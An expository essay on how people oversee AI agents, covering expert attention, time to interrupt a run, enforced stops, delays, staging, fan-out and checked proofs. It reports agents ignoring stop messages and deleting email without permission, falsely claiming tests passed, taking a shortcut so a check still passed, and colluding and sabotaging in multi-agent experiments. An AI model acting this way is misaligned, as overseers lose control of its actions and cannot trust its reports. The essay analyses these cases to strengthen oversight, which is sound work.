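Research on expertise suggests that experienced overseers may see more. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master correctly placed far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, while beginners remember single pieces.

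An engineer could likewise read a dozen commands in a trace as "backing up the records" and have attention left for the one that doesn't belong. But the random positions suggest a limit, because engineers learn their chunks from people's work, and agents sometimes do things a colleague would hardly ever do, such as reporting that all tests pass without running any.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders decide under pressure. He found that they seldom compared options. Instead, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew from experience what to expect and what to do. In his best-known case, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than such a fire should have made it, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He ordered everyone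 out shortly before the floor collapsed.

The lieutenant acted on a mismatch that he could not yet explain, and overseers who monitor an agent's trajectory need to do the same. Someone who knows what a database move normally involves can stop the agent when it edits a shared library, even if they don't yet know what the edit will break.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, later agreed that such intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Overseers of agents get good feedback on some things, such as whether an agent is stuck, but almost none on the harmful changes they miss, since a run with an undiscovered mistake looks like a success. A new model can also make their old habits of attention obsolete.

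In 2011, Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö pooled eye-tracking studies of professionals looking at images in their own fields. Experts found the relevant parts sooner, looked at them more often and looked at the rest less often. Their glances were also shorter.

Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, tracked the eyes of 13 people who played a rescue game with and without advice from a language model. The players searched a set of rooms for victims whose health they normally couldn't see. In two of the three trials, they could press a key to get directions and a five-second view of the victims' health. They then looked less at the game and more at the chat window. The drop in attention to the game was less than half as large for players the researchers classed as experts as it was for novices. Oveisi and Manjunatha suggest that the experts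 were checking the advice against the scene.

However, the researchers identified the experts by their scores on two tests of attention, and these players were not experienced rescuers or users of AI. The experts did not perform significantly better in the game. The experiment did not test wrong advice, so it can't show whether the extra looking would have caught an error.

### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

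Anthropic's February study measured experience by the number of sessions a person had completed. That count doesn't measure experience with the task itself. Someone with 750 sessions, for example, may never have moved a database.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined users' knowledge of the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert if they know which rules a script must enforce and spot a case it gets wrong.

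| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions after each prompt | about 5 | about 12 (experts) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed without any code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

People who understood the task let the agent do more between instructions and recovered more often when it ran into trouble. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so an overseer may need working knowledge of the subject more than mastery. A background in software mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software occupations had verified success, compared with 29% for everyone else.

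These results fit the research on experts, but they are less independent evidence than they look because of how the study rated expertise. Correcting the agent raises a user's expertise rating, so the study can't test whether experts correct agents more. A session that goes badly may also make its user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, but that doesn't remove this problem.

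Work can also succeed without good oversight. Anthropic counted a success as verified when, for example, tests passed or the user said they were satisfied. Version B could easily qualify, because the database reaches its new server and nobody has yet objected to the changes elsewhere.

### What experienced developers say they do

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers knew agents well, and 16 used one several times a week. They rarely watched an agent live. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the others mostly skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly and that were easy to check afterwards.

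The developers relied on signs they could notice without watching closely, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One said that after half an hour or an hour the agent "starts doing random things". Run length is a reasonable cue, since much of the signal in the desktop-agent alarm described earlier came from it, but it wouldn't help with a mistake the agent made quickly and confidently.

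Overseers who noticed a problem could not always fix it. Two developers found correcting an agent in the middle of a run inefficient and unreliable. One of them would stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

When they reviewed finished work, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
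- They skimmed the output, the explanations and the summaries of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. That is fair, but some shortcuts are riskier than others. Agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, so a plan is a poor record of the work. Tests are better evidence if somebody has checked what they cover. One developer thought that people could ignore the code altogether if the tests captured everything the designer wanted, but that condition is hard to meet.

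Overseers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects stop checking its work where they have the least knowledge to fall back on. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but both can make the same mistake, especially if they rely on the same misleading document.

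Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The survey by Salerno and colleagues reached a wider group. Of the respondents to its questions about oversight, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers. The 69.2% figure does not necessarily contradict the interviews, because a person can interrupt now and then without watching steadily.

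Only 26.2% said they watch which files the agent reads. Of the habits in the survey, this is the closest to tracking scope, which an overseer would need to do in version B.

Experience seemed to make some people pay less attention. In the survey, 31.8% reduced their oversight after an agent had proved reliable. One interviewee had worried about permission requests but "stopped caring" after many similar ones. Another, however, had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. Stakes and deadlines also mattered. While 70.1% looked more closely at important or risky work, one interviewee with three hours to deliver a feature would read nothing, test it once and ship it.

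These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and their confidence may exceed their knowledge. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what agents do, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. The survey also does not compare beginners with experienced users, so it can't show how often experience makes people more or less careful.

### A right answer by the wrong method

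In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology laboratory whose team has deep knowledge of the task. The team tests coding agents on ordinary research work. It runs them on prepared tasks and examines the results and traces afterwards, rather than watching the agents live. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two studies are not fully independent.

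One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

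General signs of trouble, such as repetition or an unusually long run, might not have revealed this. The reviewers had to know that the comparison needed an average for each fly.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also showed them what he looks at first in another task, labeling when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. He starts with a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong and the labels that follow are worthless. He can check this in seconds without reading any of the agent's code, much as the eye-tracking research would predict of an expert.

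The same graph can also mislead him. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The two lines still alternate and the graph looks right, but each label now describes the wrong moment. Counting the rows in a database move has a similar weakness, because it shows that every record arrived but not whether the agent garbled the contents.

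### Experienced pilots and complacency

Airline pilots have far more training than most people who oversee agents, and they still miss what their automation is doing. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The flight included several difficult events involving the automation. The researchers focused on the autopilot's modes, which determine what it does, such as hold an altitude or descend at a set speed.

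The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indicators showing the automation's mode. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed modes on its own. Sometimes they looked at the indicator without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

An overseer in version B could make the same mistake. Checking that the copy is progressing and the website still works is like watching speed and altitude. The overseer could miss the change in the agent's "mode" at step 22, when it goes from moving a database to repairing the systems around it.

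In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman cite the 2007 study as evidence that looking at an indicator doesn't ensure awareness of it. People can also be aware of something they haven't looked at directly. The same caution applies to the rescue game, where the researchers inferred from eye movements that the experts were verifying the advice.

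The pilots had difficulty partly because they didn't fully understand complex automation and partly because their displays made its behaviour hard to see. Both problems can be reduced, and the reactor operators who adjusted their own alarms had made important changes easier to see. Complacency, which means checking automation too little because it usually works, is harder to remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice or training doesn't eliminate it.

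Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Familiarity with agents can create this condition. A new user who approves each step has to keep returning to the agent, while an experienced user who lets it run can answer email or start a second agent. The experienced user may have a better sense of when agents fail but still miss a failure because they are busy with something else.

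Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without practice may also apply to people who review an agent's work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers catch fewer errors as AI does more of the thinking. In a small example from the developer interviews, one developer spent quite a bit of time working out how to make a change about as simple as altering a font size, because an agent had written the code.

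Another of the 17 developers still reads and approves every line in serious projects. Colleagues make decisions based on his knowledge of how the code works, and he considers it a severe problem if he isn't sure what a line does.

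## Whether a person can stop an agent in time

Even an overseer who understands every line of the code needs time to react, and how much harm monitoring can prevent depends on how much the agent does in that time.

### The time an interruption takes

An interruption has six parts, each of which takes time. The times below are invented for an overseer who is at the screen during the database move:

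| Part of the interruption | Time | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| A sign of trouble appears | 5 seconds | The trace updates only after a group of steps |
| The person notices it | 15 seconds | Email, a second agent, lunch |
| The person understands it | 12 seconds | Bare commands, unfamiliar systems |
| The person decides to step in | 6 seconds | Reluctance to stop a run that may be fine |
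| The person acts | 4 seconds | The stop button is on another device |
| The agent halts | 3 seconds | A command is already running |

The total delay is 45 seconds. The number of further steps the agent takes is:

further steps = step rate × total delay

At 20 steps a minute, the agent takes 15 more steps before the overseer halts it. In version B, an overseer who reacts to the billing edit at step 22 halts the agent after step 37. By then the agent has also changed the shared library, but not the sales report or the login service. In version A, even an instant reaction to the deletion would be too late.

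If a share q of an agent's steps is irreversible and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one of the next n steps is irreversible is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, the share was 0.8%. At that rate, the chance is about 11% over 15 further steps. An agent ten times as fast would take 150 steps in the same time, raising the chance to about 70%. To keep it below 5%, the overseer would have to halt the slower agent within 18 seconds and the faster one within two.

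At 200 steps a minute, the database move would take 18 seconds, and the agent would finish before the overseer could stop it. But copying a large table takes a while however fast the model is, so the work slows some agents down.

Most irreversible steps are ones the user wanted, so the calculated 11% is not the chance of harm. But an agent that has gone wrong is more likely than usual to take a harmful step next. Irreversible steps also cluster, since an agent that has started deleting emails will probably delete more. The calculation counts steps rather than damage, although one command can delete a single file or ten thousand. It also assumes a fixed delay, but a faster agent probably takes longer to understand because it produces more for the overseer to read.

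### How other industries handle slow reactions

Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, automatic systems should deal with fast-acting faults. Operators should not need to act until about 30 minutes after those in the control room learn that a safety system has to operate. This gives them time to detect the problem, watch how it develops, diagnose it and plan a response.

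The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. The 30 minutes is a design rule meant to make companies build safety systems that can cope without operators for a while. ONR acknowledges that it isn't based on an analysis of how long operators need. Operators may start a safety system early, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with an emergency pump.

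The guide allows exceptions, such as a crane driver who hears an alarm. The driver is already controlling the load, there are few possible faults, and the right response is always to stop the crane. An overseer who follows an agent closely can be in a similar position if pausing the agent is always safe. The comparison fails when the overseer is doing something else or when stopping halfway would leave a database unusable.

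The US regulator, the NRC, also considered a time rule for operators. According to its *Item B-17*, the NRC identified the issue in 1978 and closed it in 2000 without a new requirement, because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern. When staff assessed the issue in 1982, they used planning assumptions rather than measured failure rates. They assumed that trained operators would fail about once in every 100 times they had to act during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000.

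Financial markets move much faster than reactors. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders but made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is about 1,500 trades a second, so a 45-second delay would let through another 67,000.

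Knight's system kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the fault. The firm's risk-monitoring tool had no link to order entry, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, so orders didn't stop when the firm passed its own capital limits. Before the market opened, the trading system had also sent staff 97 automated emails about an error, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them on arrival.

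The SEC charged Knight under its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with direct market access to have risk controls, such as pre-trade limits. Software checks every order before it leaves the firm and blocks any that would exceed the limit, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The harness around an agent can do the same. In the database move, the harness could pause the agent as soon as the agent tried to change anything on a third system, and let a person decide whether to continue.

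Automated cars have to hand control back to a driver who may be thinking about something else. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when asked to in non-urgent situations. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took longer if they had been using a handheld device, and reacted faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request.

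United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. An agent could similarly raise an alarm and pause itself if nobody answers. The range of response times in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment is a reason to plan for slow overseers as well as average ones.

### The agent that kept deleting email

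In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. Instead, the agent deleted hundreds of messages, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents.

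Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on his blog with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She noticed the problem, understood it and told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Developers call this compaction. Yue's instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her describing the incident as a "rookie mistake".

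Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with a different model. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for permission. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorise it to delete anything:

| | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
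| After compaction, with the user repeating the rule | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the user's rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped the rule. Losing the rule was clearly a large part of the problem, but the agent broke it in 13 sessions even when the user repeated it.

People's real instructions seem to survive more often. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 coding sessions and found that the summaries dropped 19% of them. The summaries dropped just over 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. For the database move, "don't touch billing" is the kind of instruction most likely to be dropped.

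Yue's messages reached the model as text, so they were requests to stop, and the model could go on working. An enforced stop acts on the harness or on the agent's access, so the agent halts whatever the model does next. Yan uses Yue's case to make a similar point about permissions, that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. A rule in the harness that required approval for every deletion would have survived compaction, as Claude Code's deny rules do.

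OpenClaw offers both kinds of stop, which are easy to confuse. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message sent during a run normally guides the agent the next time the harness calls the model, but certain phrases abort the run if sent alone. The command "/stop", from OpenClaw's list of *slash commands*, also aborts the run.

Shortly after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that recognised more of these phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The current list contains all three messages Yue sent to try to stop her agent. A longer message, such as "stop, you're deleting my inbox", is still not on the list. Users can change a setting so that any new message aborts the current run.

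Aborting the run may also leave other programs running. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end any background processes it has started, so stopping them depends on the agent complying. A company moving a database could avoid relying on the agent by disabling its account on both servers and ending its open connections. The company should try this on a harmless job first, to find out how long the agent takes to halt and what state it leaves the data in.

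### When people step in, and whether it helps

People may step in late even when the stop button works. In Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, people and language models played the teacher of a simulated student who was solving brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message. The figures below come from 25 people, who each did six puzzles, and from four language models:

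| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in which the teacher stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they did so | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Interventions when the student would have been right anyway | 37% | 72% |

In a 60-step database move, 74% of the way through is about step 44, which is after the deletion in version A and at the third of the four changes in version B. The models' timing, a quarter of the way through, would have been no more useful, because neither version has gone wrong by about step 14. Two of the models typically stepped in before they had seen 100 characters of reasoning, too early to have found much evidence of a mistake.

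The study is only indirect evidence about stopping agents, because a teacher has good reason to let a student struggle and waiting caused no damage such as deleted data. Another 25 people read the student's whole reasoning before choosing whether and where to step in. They chose a point only slightly earlier than the first group did, so the first group probably wasn't late just because they were slow to recognize the problem.

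To tell whether an intervention helped, researchers need to know what the agent would have done without it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replayed runs in a simulated online shop. They restored the shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with a different one, and let the same agent continue. They did this five times, then five more times with the original action as a placebo. The difference in success rate between the two sets of replays is the effect of the intervention.

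The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. An overseer who stopped these runs and told the agent to try again could easily have taken credit for the successes. In one case, a proposed correction to a refund reduced the agent's successes from three in five continuations to none.

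Canale and Soulis also tested five AI models as live supervisors on 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed. The supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it ran and could replace one action per run. The best supervisor raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 percentage points and stepped in unnecessarily in two of the 25 successful runs. This is fairly strong evidence that one well-placed correction can rescue a run, at least in this shop and with agents making honest mistakes.

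Intervening earlier was not always better. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but was the weakest live supervisor. On the same failing runs, its corrections added 45.2 points when it had seen the whole run and knew the run had failed, but only 30.6 when it supervised live. It tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order. The agent then continued alone and could still make the same mistake later.

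The supervisors also had an advantage over a person monitoring an agent, because the agent waited for them before every irreversible action. The results are therefore better evidence for checking irreversible steps before they run than for interrupting an agent while it works.

The shop also shows how much the earlier 11% depends on the job. Failing runs averaged 66 steps, and the agent waited about 17 times per run, so roughly a quarter of the steps were irreversible. If the same share applied to an agent that didn't wait, 15 more steps would include at least one irreversible step about 99% of the time.

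### What buys time

Speeding up the overseer helps only so much. A company can gain more by making the dangerous steps slower or easier to reverse, and each way of doing so puts a gate back on a few steps:

| Measure | What waits | If nobody responds | In the database move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | An irreversible step, for a fixed time | The step runs | The harness holds each deletion for ten minutes and alerts the team |
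| Staging | The release of finished work | Nothing goes live | The agent edits a copy of billing's settings, and a person puts the copy into use |
| Undo | The step that removes the way back | The old version stays until it expires | The agent can move the backup, but only a person can erase it |
| Recovery | The choice of repair | The damage stays and may spread | A person chooses between restoring the old data and repairing the new |

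A delay must be longer than the time the overseer needs to interrupt the agent. If interrupting takes 45 seconds, a ten-second delay is useless, while a two-minute delay leaves 75 seconds to spare. The delay also protects against a faster agent, which at 200 steps a minute could take 400 other steps in those two minutes while the deletion was still waiting. The weakness is that the step goes ahead if nobody responds in time. If the harness cancels the step instead, the delay becomes stepwise approval with a deadline.

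Staging suits version B. If the agent can change only copies of the billing system, the library, the sales report and the login service, its changes affect no one until a person releases them. That person sees the changes to all four together and can ask why moving a database requires them. But staging takes work to set up, and a copy of the billing system may not behave like the real one.

A person can undo a change only while the old version exists. At least one command in Yue's screenshot was meant to move messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. If the agent did no more than that, she had that long to get them back. In version A, moving files to a trash folder on the same disk would not free any space, so the agent would have a reason to empty the folder, and the backup therefore needs to go to another disk.

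Some harm will get past all of these measures. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how an agent should repair damage it has caused. In their example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and reinstall everything. These options differ in how long they take, how much they fix and what else they might destroy.

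Li and colleagues asked people to compare 1,130 pairs of recovery plans for many kinds of accident. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. The researchers then trained a model on these judgements to choose among an agent's proposed plans, and tested it on 50 tasks in which something had already gone wrong. Human judges rated the agent's recoveries with the model 120 Elo points above its recoveries without it, which means they would prefer the recovery made with the model about two times in three.

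These results apply only once somebody or something has detected the harm, which is often the hard part. Also, on the 130 pairs of plans that two people in the study rated, their agreement about which plan was better was only slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.15 where 1 is perfect agreement.

Li and colleagues consider it impractical to rely on people for repairs as agents become more autonomous. That is a good argument for letting an agent disconnect a compromised computer at once, since somebody can reconnect it later. But wiping the disk cannot be undone and may destroy files the owner wanted to keep, so the agent should get the owner's approval first.

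## How many agents, and how capable, one person can oversee

An owner deciding whether to let an agent wipe a computer is not watching what other agents are doing. Robotics researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s when they asked how many robots one person could run, and their method for estimating the limit also applies to AI agents.

### Fan-out

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described the limit with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it before turning to something else. The number of robots one person can run is:

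fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of instructions. During those 20 minutes the person can give ten other agents two minutes each, so the fan-out is 1 + 20/2 = 11.

Olsen and Bart Wood tested the idea in 2004 by giving people more simulated robots than they could handle and measuring how many were active on average. People kept one or two robots active when using the simplest kind, and about five when the robots could plan their own routes. The researchers calculated interaction time from these results because they couldn't directly time how long someone spent thinking about a particular robot.

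Eleven is a best case, since it assumes that no agent ever has to wait for the person. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) identified three sources of waiting in the supervision of unmanned aircraft. The operator needs time to get back into an aircraft's situation, several aircraft may need help at once, and the operator may not notice that one of them needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting time to the interaction time:

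fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

With three minutes of waiting, the same person can run only 1 + 20/5 = 5 agents.

In simulations, the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control fell by up to 67% when waiting time was included. Most of the waiting came from operators who had lost track of the situation. Management by exception, which is close to trajectory monitoring, should nearly remove waiting from other causes, but the prediction was still 36% lower than it was without waiting time.

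The second formula treats every minute of waiting as a loss. That is right for an aircraft in flight, or for an agent that keeps making mistakes until somebody notices, but an agent that has stopped for approval loses only time. If the delay doesn't matter, agents can be left waiting so that one person can oversee more of them. With 20 minutes' work, three minutes' waiting and two minutes with the person, each agent's cycle takes 25 minutes, and one person can serve 12 agents.

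Both formulas also assume that the person finds out when an agent needs attention. In version B of the database move, nothing alerts the overseer, so the neglect time is however long the overseer is willing to look away. At 20 steps a minute, the agent changes the shared library 39 seconds after it edits billing. An overseer who wants to check on the agent between those two edits, and needs 30 seconds for each check, has a fan-out of 1 + 39/30, or about two. If it is enough to check before the agent reaches the login service, 93 seconds after the billing edit, the fan-out is about four.

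### How long attention lasts, and how many alarms it can take

Fan-out does not account for how long a person has been working. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed targets, had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small jumps once a second. About 12 times every half hour, the pointer made a double jump, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then levelled off, reaching 28% in the last half hour of the two-hour watch.

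Mackworth prevented the decline by giving people a half-hour rest between half-hour watches, or by telling them after each signal whether they had caught it. Companies can easily schedule similar breaks for people who oversee agents. Giving them feedback is harder, because nobody knows at the time which bad steps they have missed.

The clock test is a poor model of a skilled overseer who goes looking for problems, as the reactor operators did. It fits better when someone watches ten agents on a screen and waits for one to do something odd. Even then, a bad step is often harder to recognize than the clock's double jump, which is unmistakable to anyone who is looking.

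The usual alternative to watching is an alarm. Guidance from EEMUA, a British association of companies that run industrial plants, rates the average number of alarms an operator receives in normal running:

| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's rating |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
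| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

If each agent raises one alarm per hour of work, six agents produce one every ten minutes, and a thousand produce one every 3.6 seconds. For a thousand agents to produce only one alarm every ten minutes, each could raise one only about every 167 hours, or roughly a week of nonstop work.

These ratings come from control rooms, where operators usually have a prepared response to each alarm. An overseer may have to read a trace to respond to an alarm about an agent. If that takes five minutes, six alarms an hour fill half the overseer's time. If desktop agents made a hundred runs an hour and two failed, the alarm in *CURA*, at its 10% setting, would go off about seven times, and most of those alarms would be false.

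### Dozens of agents, and then a thousand

These estimates suggest that one person can closely oversee a handful of agents. Some teams are now far larger, and the people in charge do not watch each agent.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had taken more than 350 years to prove the theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which part of the proof should come first.

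According to the company's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Before the agents worked on an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. Lean and two external programs checked the finished proof. One of these programs, a comparator, confirmed that the agents had proved the same theorem as the one in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics.

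Anthropic then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and no person steering them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the agents finished in 28.7 hours. Before the run, Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 results from the earlier proof. One agent acted as lead and assigned work to the other 999.

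Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger proof with more people involved. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors on the project's website. Some of them may not have directed agents, but the number of agents per person may still have been ordinary.

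| | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 1,000 agents | Axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | The goal in one line, and priorities during the run | 60 statements, definitions, a sketch and 47 earlier results | A blueprint, and direction during the run |
| What software checked | The finished proof, with Lean and two external programs | Every command and file edit before it ran, all actions again offline, and each submitted proof | Every logical step, with Lean |
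| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh of that | 43.1 million lines |

These proofs were too long for anyone to check by reading them. Reading Axiom's at one line a second, 40 hours a week, would take almost six years.

The agents in the 1,000-agent run also had no internet access, and each worked in its own sandbox. A person who trusts the sandbox, the classifier and Lean doesn't need to know what any particular agent is doing. The fan-out formula is of little use here, because the interaction time during the run was zero.

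### Why proofs are a favourable case

If a proof passes Lean's checker, it is right, however the agents reached it. They can go in circles, pursue bad ideas or misunderstand each other, and at worst they waste computing time. The person overseeing them has to read only the statement of the theorem, which for Fermat's Last Theorem is a few lines long.

The database move has no equivalent. Software can count the records on both servers, but no short statement covers everything the company wants to keep the same. The agent in version B would pass any test that covered only the move. A later check also can't undo the effects of deletions and emails, whereas a faulty proof does no harm before it is checked.

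People still have work to do in the favourable case, because an agent can correctly prove a statement that doesn't mean what its overseer thinks. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), Auguste Poiroux said his team handled this in another project by manually checking the critical statements, which they called an important part of human supervision.

The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to read, but the intermediate steps of its Lean proof are harder. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the proof with the mathematical papers behind it and found that the intermediate results don't always match. Some cover only the special case that the proof needed. None of the differences he examined was an error, but someone who reused such a result under its familiar name could be misled. Asher relied on two AI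 agents for the comparison, one to make it and one to challenge it.

The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have patched it. The bug doesn't show that anything is wrong with the 13 million lines, but it is a good reason to run a second, independently written checker, as Anthropic did.

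Ordinary software projects rely on much weaker checks. *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes building a video game with agents that run day and night on several computers. Corwin accepts about eight code changes a day and spends an hour in the evening playing the result. An hour of play is a good way to find out whether the game works and is fun, but it is unlikely to reveal whether the game handles players' passwords safely.

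### Agents that affect each other

Cummings and Mitchell modelled aircraft that worked independently, but agents on a team build on each other's work, so one agent's mistake can reach all the others. The early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving to a platform with a shared map of the remaining proofs fixed this, and in the later run the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

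Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of Claude agents showed coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Agents worked well when they could treat each other as tools, with clear requests and answers, but had more trouble as long-lived equals with their own goals. Anthropic also warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might add up to a bad result for the group.

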